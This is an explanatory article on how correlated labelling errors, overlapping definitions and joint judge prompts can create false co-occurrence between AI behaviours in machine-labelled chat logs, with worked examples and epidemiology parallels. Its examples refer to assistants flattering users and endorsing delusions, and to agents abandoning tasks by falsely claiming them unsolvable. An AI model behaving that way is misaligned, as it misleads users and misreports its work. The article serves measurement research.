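# False co-occurrence of AI behaviours from correlated labelling errors and overlapping definitions

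## Measuring which behaviours occur together in machine-labelled conversations

False co-occurrence is an apparent link between two AI behaviours that comes from how conversations were labelled rather than from the conversations themselves. It has become a practical problem because AI companies and researchers have far more chat logs than people can read. They use a language model to label undesired behaviours, then report how often each one occurs and which ones occur together. For example, in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) applied 28 codes to 391,562 messages and charted which codes tend to follow which.

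A reader told that flattery and the endorsement of delusions occur together may well conclude that the chatbot has one fault and needs one remedy. Whether that is right depends on what produced the association, and judging that requires knowing how the association is calculated.

### From logs to labels

Measuring a behaviour starts with defining it. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several partner organisations, advises analysts to read some transcripts by hand before writing the definition, which should include examples of what does and does not count as the behaviour. The definition then goes into the prompt of a judge, a language model that decides whether, or how strongly, a text shows the behaviour. Alternatively, it guides the training of a behaviour classifier, a model that outputs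 a label or a probability for that behaviour.

The results depend a good deal on how a behaviour's definition is worded. The guide gives the example of a judge that looks for refusals by AI agents. When the team checked its results, they noticed that some agents gave up and claimed that the task was unsolvable, so they rewrote the definition of "indirect refusal" to include these cases. This changed the set of refusals even though the transcripts were the same.

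Many judges return a grade instead of a yes or no, so the analyst also needs a threshold. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations. A larger one then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each behaviour, and for several results the researchers counted a conversation as positive if it was rated "moderate" or higher. The resulting yes or no is the machine label. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also produces more false positives.

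To check the machine labels, humans label a sample of the same texts, and the analyst treats these reference labels as the truth. The judge's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Some validation figures can't be converted into these rates. Over 95% of the ratings that Sharma and colleagues checked fell within one severity level of the human rating, but a mild case rated moderate also falls within one level, even though that error changes the label from no to yes.

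This example uses an invented set of 100,000 conversations and two behaviours. Flattery means the assistant praises the user more than the conversation justifies. Delusion endorsement means the assistant confirms a belief plainly out of touch with reality. The example assumes that every conversation has reference labels, which would never happen in practice. According to these labels, flattery occurs in 4,000 conversations (a prevalence of 4%) and delusion endorsement in 2,000 (2%).

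The judge flags 3,040 of the 4,000 conversations with flattery, so its sensitivity is 76%. It leaves 95,040 of the other 96,000 unflagged, so its specificity is 99%. The rates are the same for delusion endorsement, where it flags 1,520 of the 2,000 conversations with the behaviour and leaves 97,020 of the other 98,000 unflagged. True and false flags together total 4,000 for flattery and 2,500 for delusion endorsement.

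When a behaviour is rare, many of its flags can be false even if the judge's specificity is 99%. In the example, 980 of the 2,500 flags for delusion endorsement (39%) are false. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential for distorting the user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. For a behaviour with that true prevalence, a judge with the example's error rates would raise about 58 true flags and 999 false ones per 100,000 conversations.

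### The two-by-two table and what one can compute from it

With two machine labels on every conversation, the analyst sorts the conversations into four cells. In the example they fall like this:

| | Flagged for delusion endorsement | Not flagged for it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for flattery | 400 | 3,600 | 4,000 |
| Not flagged for flattery | 2,100 | 93,900 | 96,000 |
| Total | 2,500 | 97,500 | 100,000 |

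The four inner cells are a, b, c and d, from left to right and top to bottom, and the total is N. All the usual measures of association are calculated from these numbers.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of delusion endorsement, given flattery | a / (a + b) | 10% |
| Probability of flattery, given delusion endorsement | a / (a + c) | 16% |
| Lift | aN / ((a + b)(a + c)) | 4.0 |
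| Odds ratio | ad / (bc) | 4.97 |
| Phi coefficient | (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) | 0.098 |

The conditional probabilities are the easiest measure to understand, but also the easiest to misread, because they depend on which label is the condition and mean little without a baseline. Ten per cent of the conversations with a flattery flag also have a delusion flag, compared with 2.5% of all conversations. Lift accounts for the baseline by dividing the observed overlap by the overlap expected if the two labels were independent. In that case, 4% of the 2,500 delusion flags, or 100, would fall on conversations with a flattery flag. The table has 400, so the lift is 4. A lift of 1 would mean no association.

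The odds ratio compares odds instead of probabilities. The odds of a delusion flag are 400 to 3,600 among conversations with a flattery flag and 2,100 to 93,900 among the rest. This gives an odds ratio of 4.97, where 1 again means no association. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables, and 0 means no association.

These measures always point in the same direction: if lift is above 1, the odds ratio is also above 1 and phi is above 0. But their sizes can differ greatly. The same 400 conversations give a lift of 4, which looks strong, and a phi of 0.098, which looks weak. Lift and the odds ratio are fairly close for rare behaviours but diverge for common ones. For example, two behaviours that each occur in half of all conversations, and together in 40%, have a lift of 1.6 and an odds ratio of 16.

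Part of the trouble is that lift has a maximum, equal to 1 divided by the prevalence of the more common behaviour. That maximum is 25 in the table above, and 2 for behaviours present in half of all conversations. *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules* (2013) describes two rules that both have a lift of 1.95, but score 0.975 and 0.195 when lift is rescaled to the range possible for each rule.

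Medical researchers had the same difficulty measuring which diseases occur in the same patient. In *A Dynamic Network Approach for the Study of Human Phenotypes*, Hidalgo, Blumm and colleagues (2009) used hospital claims from 13 million elderly Americans to compute both phi and a "relative risk" with the same formula as lift. Relative risk overstated the links between rare diseases, and phi understated the links between a rare disease and a common one. When the team drew a network of the strongest links, relative risk produced fairly tidy groups of rare diseases, while phi produced a network of very common diseases that were widely connected. The team did not choose between the two measures. It also helps to check which formula a study uses, since *Clustering Diagnoses From 58 Million Patient Visits in Finland* lists three variants of relative risk alone.

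The choice of which conversations go into the table matters even more than the choice of measure. Suppose a screening model removed 80,000 of the conversations with neither flag, and the analyst built the table from the remaining 20,000. The expected overlap is now 4,000 × 2,500 / 20,000, or 500, while the observed overlap is still 400. Lift drops to 0.8, so the two behaviours now seem to occur together less often than chance would predict, instead of more often. Keeping the screened-out conversations in the table as negatives avoids this, but then any conversation with both behaviours that the screen wrongly drops is mislabelled for both. Sharma and colleagues report that their screen kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept.

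### Rare behaviours and small counts

Lift divides the observed overlap by the expected overlap, which is very small for rare behaviours, so a few chance co-occurrences can produce a high lift. Hahsler and Hornik (2008), in *New Probabilistic Interest Measures for Association Rules*, consider two unrelated items that each appear in 1% of 10,000 shopping baskets. By chance, the items would share one basket on average. But the probability that they share two or more is 0.264, so about one time in four their lift will be at least 2. Hahsler and Hornik also simulated a grocery's sales with no associations between items. After they excluded combinations found in fewer than 0.1% of baskets, 50 rules still had a lift above 2.

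Severe behaviours in chat logs can be much rarer than 1%. If two unrelated behaviours each appear in 76 of 100,000 conversations, the expected number of conversations with both is about 0.06, so a single such conversation gives a lift of 17. A study with 28 codes has 378 pairs, and ranking them by lift will tend to put these chance overlaps near the top.

Hahsler and Hornik suggest dividing by a count that chance would rarely exceed, instead of by the average count expected from chance. The 400 conversations in the example easily pass any such test, because with 100 expected, chance would almost never produce more than 130. So the association between the two machine labels is real in the sense that it would reappear in another 100,000 conversations labelled the same way. But it would also reappear if the judge had created it, because more data reduces sampling error but not labelling error.

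### Messages, windows, conversations, users

Measuring which behaviours occur together requires choosing a unit. Two behaviours can occur in the same message, in a short window of messages, in the same conversation or with the same user. In the study by Moore and colleagues, the window is the three messages that follow a given one. The results may differ depending on the unit.

If flattery appears in 2% of messages and delusion endorsement in 1%, scattered at random except that they never share a message, their message-level lift is 0. Both appear in 1.6% of 10-message conversations but in 99% of 500-message conversations, because longer conversations give each behaviour more chances to appear. Pooling 90,000 of the short conversations with 10,000 of the long ones gives a conversation-level lift of 2.3. This is entirely due to the difference in length, since the lift is slightly below 1 within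 the short conversations and 1.0 within the long ones.

Labelling whole conversations instead of single messages also changes the error rates, so a specificity measured on messages cannot be used for conversations. Suppose a judge labels single messages with 99.9% specificity, its errors are independent, and one flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation. It will then wrongly flag about 1% of 10-message conversations that lack the behaviour, and about 39% of 500-message ones.

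The smallest unit is not necessarily the best one. As Dubois and colleagues point out, no single message can show that an agent is inconsistent across a conversation. However, *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) compared human and simulated conversations and found that labelling each turn revealed differences that ratings of whole conversations missed. At the level of users, one person may contribute hundreds of similar conversations, which provide less evidence than the same number from different users. And if every user eventually meets both behaviours, lift is exactly 1 and provides no further information.

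### Four explanations of one association

If the unit is settled and the lift is 4, the 400 conversations could have ended up in the same cell in any of four ways. No measure computed from the table can distinguish between them.

One behaviour may lead to the other. Flattery might encourage a user to propose a grander theory, which the assistant then endorses. If so, a company that trained its model not to flatter could also expect it to endorse fewer delusions, and it would make sense to treat the two behaviours as one problem.

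Two behaviours may also occur together because they share a common cause, such as conversation length, as the pooled example showed, or topic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those on software development. Differences of that size are enough to produce a large lift on their own. If two behaviours each occur in 8% of conversations on one topic, which makes up a tenth of the traffic, and in 0.5% of all other conversations, and are independent within each group, the overall lift is 4.2. An analyst can check for a common cause by computing the association separately within topics and within bands of length. If the association disappears there, removing one behaviour will probably not affect the other, and it is more useful to ask what goes wrong in conversations on that topic.

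Correlated labelling errors can make two behaviours appear to occur together even when they are unconnected. This happens when the two labels are wrong on the same conversations more often than expected by chance. For example, the judge might falsely flag an emotional conversation full of exclamation marks for both flattery and delusion endorsement. Halo, the tendency of a rater's general impression to influence every score, has the same effect. The judge is what needs repair, but the company would be looking for a shared cause of two separate faults. It might even drop one of its two monitors because the other seems to cover most of the same cases.

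Overlapping definitions can produce an association between two behaviours even when the judge makes no errors. For example, if an assistant tells a user that only a mind as sharp as his could have noticed that the neighbours are spying on him, a careful human would label the sentence as both flattery and delusion endorsement. The association then arises because two definitions in the codebook cover the same act. It may be right to treat the two as one problem in those conversations, but the association is not evidence that one behaviour leads to the other, and a company that adds the two counts will report the same act twice.

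## How correlated errors create an association that is not there

Epidemiologists faced this problem long before anyone labelled chat logs. When they study whether an exposure, such as a drug, is associated with a disease, their record of either one can be wrong, just as either machine label can. Whether the errors make the association look too weak or too strong depends more on which cases they affect than on how many there are.

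### Two ways in which errors can be connected

The judge's errors in labelling one behaviour may depend on whether the other behaviour is actually present. Such errors are called differential. Errors are nondifferential if the judge's sensitivity and specificity for flattery don't depend on whether the conversation contains delusion endorsement, and vice versa. *Information bias*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, gives the example of patients who remember past exposures better than healthy people do, because they have been searching for an explanation of their disease. In a chat log, the judge might mistake ordinary politeness for flattery more often when the assistant has endorsed a delusion elsewhere in the conversation.

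An error in one label may also be correlated with an error in the other. Errors are independent if, among conversations with the same true content, a mistake on one label makes a mistake on the other neither more nor less likely. *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* (Penning de Vries, van Smeden and Groenwold, 2020) gives the formal condition, which is that the probability of any pair of labels, given the truth, equals the product of the two separate probabilities. Otherwise the errors are correlated, which epidemiologists call "dependent". *Five myths about measurement error in epidemiological research* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) gives the example that people who misreport whether they stuck to an exercise programme may also misreport their weight. Similarly, an emotional conversation in a chat log may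 wrongly get both flags.

Errors can be correlated without being differential, or differential without being correlated. Hernán and Cole (2009), in *Causal Diagrams and Measurement Bias*, illustrate the combinations with a study of statins and liver damage. Haphazard typing mistakes in medical records are independent and nondifferential. If the data come from telephone interviews, a patient's poor memory can make the answers about both the drug and the disease wrong, so the errors are correlated but still nondifferential. If the disease is dementia instead of liver damage, it impairs the patient's memory of the drug, so the errors are differential. Hernán and Cole show that two unrelated variables are sure to stay unrelated in the data only when the errors are both independent and nondifferential.

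Measuring one variable without knowing the other does not guarantee nondifferential errors, according to van Smeden and colleagues. For example, people with a strong family history of a disease may report that history more accurately and are also more likely to fall ill later, so reporting errors can differ between people who fall ill and people who don't. Cutting a graded score into categories can also make errors differential, which matters for judges that grade severity. A conversation just below the threshold for flattery is more likely to be falsely flagged than one with no praise. If delusion endorsement becomes more common as praise increases, it will be more common in conversations just below the threshold, and the false-positive rate for flattery will be higher where delusion endorsement is present.

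### Splitting the association into two parts

Causal diagrams show whether a bias can arise but not how large it is, so the size has to come from arithmetic. Let A be the true presence of flattery and B that of delusion endorsement, each 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let A′ and B′ be the machine labels. The covariance of two yes-or-no variables is the share of conversations with both, minus the share that chance would give:

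cov(A′, B′) = P(A′ and B′) − P(A′) × P(B′)

Multiplying this by the number of conversations gives the excess overlap. In the previous section's table, the excess was 400 − 100 = 300 conversations.

The next step is to sort the conversations by their true content into four groups: both behaviours, flattery only, delusion endorsement only, and neither. A standard identity, the law of total covariance, then splits the covariance into an average within the groups, weighted by their size, and a covariance between the groups' averages:

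cov(A′, B′) = E[cov(A′, B′ | A, B)] + cov(E[A′ | A, B], E[B′ | A, B])

Within a group, every conversation has the same true content, so the labels vary together only if their errors do. The first term is therefore zero when the errors are independent.

The second term becomes simpler when the errors are nondifferential. The judge then flags a share of conversations equal to its sensitivity wherever flattery is present, and a share equal to 1 minus its specificity wherever flattery is absent, regardless of the other behaviour. One line covers both cases:

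E[A′ | A, B] = (1 − specificity) + J_A × A, where J_A = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags cases and non-cases at the same rate. Adding a constant doesn't change a covariance, and the two J factors can be taken outside it. This leaves:

cov(A′, B′) = E[cov(A′, B′ | A, B)] + J_A × J_B × cov(A, B)

The first part comes from the errors and the second from the conversations, but a table of machine labels shows only their sum. In the earlier table, J is 0.75 for both labels. If the errors were independent, the true excess would be 300 / 0.75², or 533, and the true lift would be about 7.7. If correlated errors produced all 300, the true lift would be 1.

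### The same error rates with and without correlation

To show the effect each part can have, this example uses new figures for the 100,000 conversations, chosen so that the right answer is known in advance. Flattery and delusion endorsement each occur independently in 1,000 conversations (1%), so they occur together in 10. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% for both behaviours. For each behaviour, it raises 900 true flags and 990 false ones, or 1,890 in total.

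The table gives the expected number of conversations with both flags under three assumptions about the false positives.

| True content | Conversations | Both flags: independent errors | Both flags: some false positives shared | Both flags: all false positives shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both behaviours | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Flattery only | 990 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Delusion endorsement only | 990 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
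| Neither | 98,010 | 10 | 294 | 980 |
| Total | 100,000 | 36 | 320 | 1,006 |
| Lift | | 1.0 | 9.0 | 28 |
| Odds ratio | | 1.0 | 12.5 | 125 |

If the errors are independent, the judge wrongly gives both flags to 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, of the conversations with neither behaviour, which is about 10 conversations. The total of 36 conversations with both flags is what chance would give for two labels with 1,890 flags each, so the judge's many mistakes don't create an association.

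In the next column, 0.3% of the conversations with neither behaviour get both flags instead of 0.01%. The lift rises to 9, and only 8 of the 320 conversations with both flags contain both behaviours, while 294 contain neither. A correlation of only about 0.29 between the errors in conversations with neither behaviour is enough to produce this. In that group, the covariance of the errors is 0.003 − 0.0001 = 0.0029, and the variance of each label is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If the two labels' false positives in that group all fell on the same conversations, the correlation would be 1 and the lift about 28.

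Validating each label separately would not reveal any of this. In all three columns, the judge wrongly flags 980 of the 98,010 conversations for flattery and 980 for delusion endorsement. Both labels have 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity whether the lift is 1 or 28.

The two errors can be correlated even if neither influences the other. Imagine that one conversation in 30 is hard to judge. The judge wrongly flags 30% of the hard ones for flattery and, independently, 30% for delusion endorsement, and it never wrongly flags the rest. Each label then has a false-positive rate of 1%, and 9% of the hard conversations, or 0.3% of all conversations, get both false flags. These are the figures in the middle column. *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification*, a paper on vaccine studies, describes a similar situation, in which some patients' medical records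 contain little information about either the vaccine or the disease.

This is why Penning de Vries and colleagues define independence relative to the characteristics that the analyst takes into account. The errors are independent among the hard conversations and among the rest. An analyst who could tell which conversations were hard could compute the association separately in each group, and it would disappear. But neither machine label identifies the hard conversations, so the analyst would need an additional measurement to find them.

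Differential errors can create an association even if the judge's errors are otherwise independent. Suppose the specificity for flattery is 90% in conversations with delusion endorsement and 99% in all others. The number of conversations with both flags rises from 36 to 116, and the lift rises to 3.1. Across the whole set, specificity for flattery falls only from 99% to 98.9%, too small a drop for a validation sample of ordinary size to detect. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* (2008) warns against relying on errors being approximately nondifferential, because such errors do not necessarily weaken an association, even when they are independent.

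### What independent errors do to a real association

Many epidemiologists learned that nondifferential errors bias an association towards "the null", meaning no association. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005) argued in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* that nondifferential errors don't guarantee this. The decomposition shows that the first term must also be zero. Van Smeden and colleagues likewise say that when both variables contain errors, the direction of the bias is predictable only for two yes-or-no variables with strictly independent and nondifferential errors. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* still describes the belief that nondifferential errors are enough as a common misconception.

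Where the rule does hold, the measured lift can fall far below the true lift. Suppose flattery and delusion endorsement really occur together in 100 conversations instead of the 10 expected by chance, a true lift of 10. With independent errors, the judge gives both flags to 107 conversations, and the lift is only 3.0. Both J factors are 0.89, so the excess overlap shrinks by just a fifth, from 90 to 71. The lift falls mostly because false positives nearly double the number of flags, which raises the overlap expected by chance from 10 to 36. A strong real association can therefore have a measured lift of 3 in one study, while correlated errors produce a lift of 9 in another study where there is no real association.

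Specificity matters much more than sensitivity here. In *Things Don't Always Go as Expected*, Whitcomb and Naimi (2020) simulated 500 studies of 5,000 people for each of 25 combinations of sensitivity and specificity. One person in ten had the exposure, which doubled the risk of disease, and the disease data contained no errors. When the measurement missed 60% of exposed people but had perfect specificity, the average risk ratio was 1.85 instead of 2. When it identified every exposed person but had a specificity of 80%, the average was 1.36. IARC's chapter explains that specificity matters in studies of rare occupational exposures because low specificity produces so many false positives that they outnumber the true ones.

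The weakening occurs on average, but not in every study. With a sensitivity of 95% and perfect specificity, 46% of Whitcomb and Naimi's simulated studies gave a higher risk ratio than they would have with the true exposures. Most of these overestimates were small.

### Rare behaviours are the most vulnerable

As behaviours become rarer, the overlap expected by chance shrinks quickly, but the number of shared false positives hardly falls, because almost every conversation lacks both behaviours and so can be wrongly flagged for them.

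Only the prevalence and the specificity change in the next table. The two behaviours remain unrelated, the sensitivity stays at 90%, and the correlation between false positives in conversations with neither behaviour stays at 0.29.

| True prevalence of each behaviour | Lift at 99% specificity | Lift at 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.03 |
| 1% | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 25 | 82 |

These correlated errors would matter little for behaviours that occur in a tenth of conversations. At a prevalence of 0.1%, close to what Sharma and colleagues found for severe potential to distort beliefs, they produce a lift that readers would take for a major finding.

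The bottom row also shows that a more accurate judge can inflate the lift further. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% cuts the conversations with both flags from about 301 to 30, but the number expected by chance falls proportionally more, from 12 to 0.36, so the lift more than triples. The excess overlap falls from 289 conversations to 29, which is a good reason to report it alongside the lift.

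Correlated misses matter far less for rare behaviours. In the running example, only 10 conversations contain both behaviours. If the judge always missed both or neither, it would flag both in 9 of these conversations instead of 8.

In 1992, the epidemiologist Petter Kristensen showed that correlated errors can cause a large bias even at low error rates when both the exposure and the disease are rare, and he proposed dealing with it through study design. One such design takes the two variables from different sources. *Work-life conflict and associations with work- and nonwork-related factors*, a survey of Swiss employees, acknowledges that this would have strongly reduced its risk of correlated errors, since the same people reported both their work-life conflict and their health. For chat logs, the equivalent would be to label the two behaviours with different judges that have as little in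 common as possible.

The Swiss survey also gives a less convincing reason not to worry about correlated errors. It found similar associations for every health outcome and argues that the same error would be unlikely to affect all of them. But respondents who overstate every complaint would produce this pattern. A judge that is too harsh on certain conversations will likewise link each undesired behaviour to all the others, so similar associations across a whole codebook are not evidence against correlated errors.

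### A disputed link between left-handedness and immune disease

Geschwind and Behan (1982), in *Left-handedness*, proposed that left-handed people have more immune disease, migraine and learning disorders, and tested this by comparing strongly left-handed with strongly right-handed people. If a study like this relies on questionnaires for both handedness and illness, some people may be more inclined than others to report anything unusual about themselves. They would overstate both their left-handedness and their illness, and the study would find a link even if there were none.

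In *Handedness, immune disorders and information bias* (1990), Kahan, Dellatolas and colleagues compared answers to a ten-item handedness questionnaire from patients with lupus, type I diabetes, Graves' disease or migraine with those from a random sample of the general population. They found no significant difference. In 1992, Michel Chavance, a member of the team, and other colleagues reinterpreted the link between handedness and immune disorders in terms of correlated errors.

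The 1990 result fits that reading, since a patient's tendency to over-report can more easily produce a "yes" on a form than a diagnosis of lupus. But a real, modest difference could also fail to reach significance, and diagnosed patients are a different group from people who report an allergy in a survey. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know the same people's true status on both variables.

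### When correlated errors hide an association

Positively correlated errors can also hide a real negative association between two behaviours. Flattery and scolding the user might be an example. Assume that each occurs in 20% of conversations but that both occur in only 1%, where chance would give 4%, so the true lift is 0.25. The judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% for both. With independent errors, the lift of the machine labels would be 0.72, which is still below 1. But if the false positives in conversations with neither behaviour have a correlation of 0.35, the lift is 1.00, and the analyst concludes that the two behaviours are unrelated.

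A lift below 1 can therefore be more trustworthy than a lift above 1. If the errors are nondifferential and positively correlated, the first term of the decomposition is positive, so the total can only be negative if the true covariance is negative. VanderWeele and Hernán worked out rules of this kind for exposures and diseases in *Results on differential and dependent measurement error*. As *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* summarises them, an observed negative association is stronger evidence of a truly negative effect when the errors are positively correlated than when they are independent. A positive association supports a positive effect if the errors are uncorrelated, but an analyst of machine labels cannot assume that they are.

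Negatively correlated errors can hide a real positive association, for example if a judge tends to choose one label per conversation and leave the other out. In the case with a true lift of 10, 100 conversations contain both behaviours. If the judge's sensitivity were lowered to 50% and its misses were independent, it would give both flags to 25 of these conversations, and the overall lift would be 2.0. If it instead flagged exactly one behaviour in each of the 100, with sensitivity still 50% for each behaviour, the lift would drop to 0.85. A judge with 90% sensitivity could not reduce the lift nearly as much, because it would have to flag both behaviours in at least 80 of the 100 conversations.

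When errors are both correlated and differential, the direction of the bias is hard to guess. Penning de Vries and colleagues used data on 33,007 people who had survived a heart attack. After adjustment for confounding, statin users had lower odds of another attack within a year (odds ratio 0.573). The researchers then added artificial errors that were correlated and differential to the records of statin use and heart attacks, and the adjusted odds ratio rose to 1.12, turning the apparent benefit into slight harm. Correcting only the errors in the heart attack records brought the odds ratio down to 0.934, so most of the original association was still missing.

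## Errors that arise when one prompt asks for several labels

Two labels can share errors because one judge wrote both in the same reply. Analysts ask for labels together to save money. Asking separately about each of 28 behaviours in the 391,562 messages that Moore and colleagues coded would take almost 11 million calls to the judge. A joint prompt, which lists every definition and asks for every label at once, takes one call per message. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) calculate that coding 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 calls if each call covers one text and one variable, but only 4,000 if each covers 25 texts and all four variables.

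### How one reply links two labels

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything that comes before it, including what the model has already written. If a joint prompt asks about flattery first, the judge's answer on flattery becomes part of the text from which it produces its answer on delusion endorsement. For a given conversation, the probability of a pair of labels is:

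P(A′, B′ | text) = P(A′ | text) × P(B′ | text, A′)

With separate prompts, the last factor is just P(B′ | text), because the judge never sees its first answer.

Anchoring is the pull of an earlier value on a later judgement. In the previous section's example, flattery and delusion endorsement are unrelated, and each occurs in 1% of 100,000 conversations. Suppose the judge labels flattery first, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and anchoring makes its false-positive rate for delusion endorsement 30% after a "yes" on flattery and 0.7% after a "no". Its sensitivity for delusion endorsement stays at 90%. Of the 98,010 conversations with neither behaviour, 980 get a false flattery flag, and 294 of those also get a false delusion flag. In the previous section, hard-to-judge conversations also led to 294 double false positives, and the lift was 9.

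Anchoring has a larger effect than that, because a correct flattery flag biases the next label as much as a false one does. The judge correctly flags flattery in 891 conversations that contain no delusion endorsement, and it wrongly adds a delusion flag to 267 of them. In total, 578 conversations now have both flags, and the lift is about 14. The specificity for delusion endorsement has fallen only from 99% to 98.7%.

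Halo can also link the labels, because the judge's general impression of the conversation affects both, so neither label has to influence the other. An analyst can try to tell halo from anchoring by reversing the order of the questions. Anchoring should move the extra false positives to whichever behaviour is now asked about second, but halo should not.

A joint prompt also puts each definition beside the others, which can raise or lower the measured overlap between labels. A judge that reads the definitions of flattery and delusion endorsement together may treat both as names for a bad conversation, which would add false overlaps. Or it may reserve the flattery label for praise unrelated to the delusion, which would remove true ones.

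### Experiments on anchoring

In an early experiment, reported in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order, in one reply. Experts had rated the same summaries on the same four qualities. GPT-4's scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, so the second score added almost nothing to the first. The experts' scores for those two qualities had a correlation of 0.315.

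The gap between those two figures probably overstates the effect of the joint prompt. The experts rated most summaries 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and scores that vary so little tend to correlate weakly with other scores. The comparison also doesn't include GPT-4's scores from separate prompts, so it can't show how much of the 0.979 comes from anchoring and how much from halo.

In a second test, which varied only the order, Stureborg and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for the same four scores with coherence in first, second, third or fourth place. The rank correlation between its coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400, 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368 respectively. The judge did slightly worse when it had already written other scores, as anchoring would predict, but the test did not directly measure whether the errors on different criteria coincided.

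Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found similarly high correlations in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions on which a judge compares two chatbots' answers. Each of four judges compared the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave an overall verdict in the same reply. Although the prompt included an instruction not to mix the criteria, the rank correlation averaged over the judges was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria.

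Part of the correlation may be real, since a correct answer is often also complete, and there is no human benchmark to compare the correlations with. The definitions also contribute, because the judge's prompt stated that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

Feuer and colleagues argue that the joint prompt is not the cause, because scoring criteria one at a time changed the scores greatly but left the ranking of the chatbots largely the same. That test doesn't show whether the joint prompt affects associations between criteria. A chatbot's rank depends on its average score over many questions, and the averages can keep their order whether or not a judge's errors on two criteria fall on the same answers. Answering the question would require comparing the correlations between criteria under joint and separate prompts.

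In these studies, the first score reflects the quality of the text as well as the judge's errors, so a high correlation can't show that one score influenced the next. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, avoided this problem by making up the earlier score. Eight judges rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below 4, the threshold for acceptance. Seven of the eight judges gave lower ratings than they did without this information, by between 0.025 and 0.706 points on average. Because the previous score was random, an unbiased judge would have ignored it.

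The same study also tested labels. It used 219 messages from a company's compliance system that an earlier classifier had labelled correctly, and gave GPT-4.1 a wrong label as the previous result. Of the 167 messages that GPT-4.1 labelled correctly without this information, it switched to the wrong label on 17, or 10%. When told to disregard earlier results, it switched on only 7 of the 163 that it otherwise got right. But the same instruction did not reduce the downward shift in numerical ratings of one summary, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it.

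This is good evidence that judges anchor on earlier scores, but only indirect evidence about joint prompts. The earlier score was for the same question about the same text, whereas in a joint prompt the earlier label is for a different behaviour and comes from the judge itself. The prompt also mentioned the revision and the attempt number, so the previous score may not explain the whole shift.

### Halo in twelve essay judges

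Teachers who mark essays on several criteria have long had the same problem, and researchers in educational measurement have developed ways to measure it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applies these methods to 12 LLM judges from four providers, some of them newer than the models in the studies above. Each judge scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. It scored each essay three times, giving scores on all five criteria in one reply. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and most decision rules before collecting the scores, but no independent party confirmed the date.

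The raw correlations between a judge's scores on different criteria ranged from .48 to .79. They don't prove halo, because a student who builds a good argument probably also writes good sentences. The human scores for the same essays had a raw correlation of .64. A measure of halo first has to remove the part of the correlation that comes from the essays themselves.

Sunkavalli did this with a many-facet Rasch model, which predicts each score from the essay and the circumstances of the scoring:

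log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ_k

The left side is the log odds of a score in category k rather than the category just below. On the right, θ is the quality of the essay, α the severity of the judge, δ the difficulty of the criterion, ρ an adjustment for each of the three rounds of scoring, and τ_k the difficulty of reaching category k. Once fitted, the model gives an expected score for each essay, judge and criterion. Subtracting this from the actual score and dividing by the predicted standard deviation gives a standardised residual. Residual halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals across the ten pairs of criteria.

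For example, suppose the model rates an essay as average, but one judge scores it 40 points higher on every criterion than the model predicts after allowing for that judge's usual severity. All five residuals are then positive. If the judge scores another essay 40 points lower than predicted on every criterion, all five are negative. A judge that often does this has a high residual halo.

This resembles the first term in the previous section's decomposition, the covariance between labels among conversations with the same true content, except that the model's estimate of an essay's quality stands in for the truth. The model gives each essay only one quality estimate, so if an essay really is strong on two related criteria and weak on the rest, the model will count some of this real similarity as halo.

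The judges' average residual halo was .264, with individual judges ranging from .15 to .49. The pre-registered comparison was with trained human raters, who had scored two sets of English essays and averaged .148. The judges' average was .116 higher, just over the required margin of .10. But the human raters' halo differed greatly between the two sets, falling between .00 and .07 on one and reaching .26 on the other. The judges also used different criteria from the human raters and scored Portuguese essays rather than English ones.

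Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the judges score the English essays on the human raters' criteria and fitted one model per set to the judges' and humans' scores together, which reversed the result.

| Essay set | Judges' residual halo | Median judge | The two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English set 7 | .07 to .36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| English set 8 | .27 to .58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set, so the audit offers no credible evidence that judges have more halo than trained people. It also does not establish that they have less. Sunkavalli calls the question unresolved, partly because the matched check came after the first result was known and might not have happened if that result had been different.

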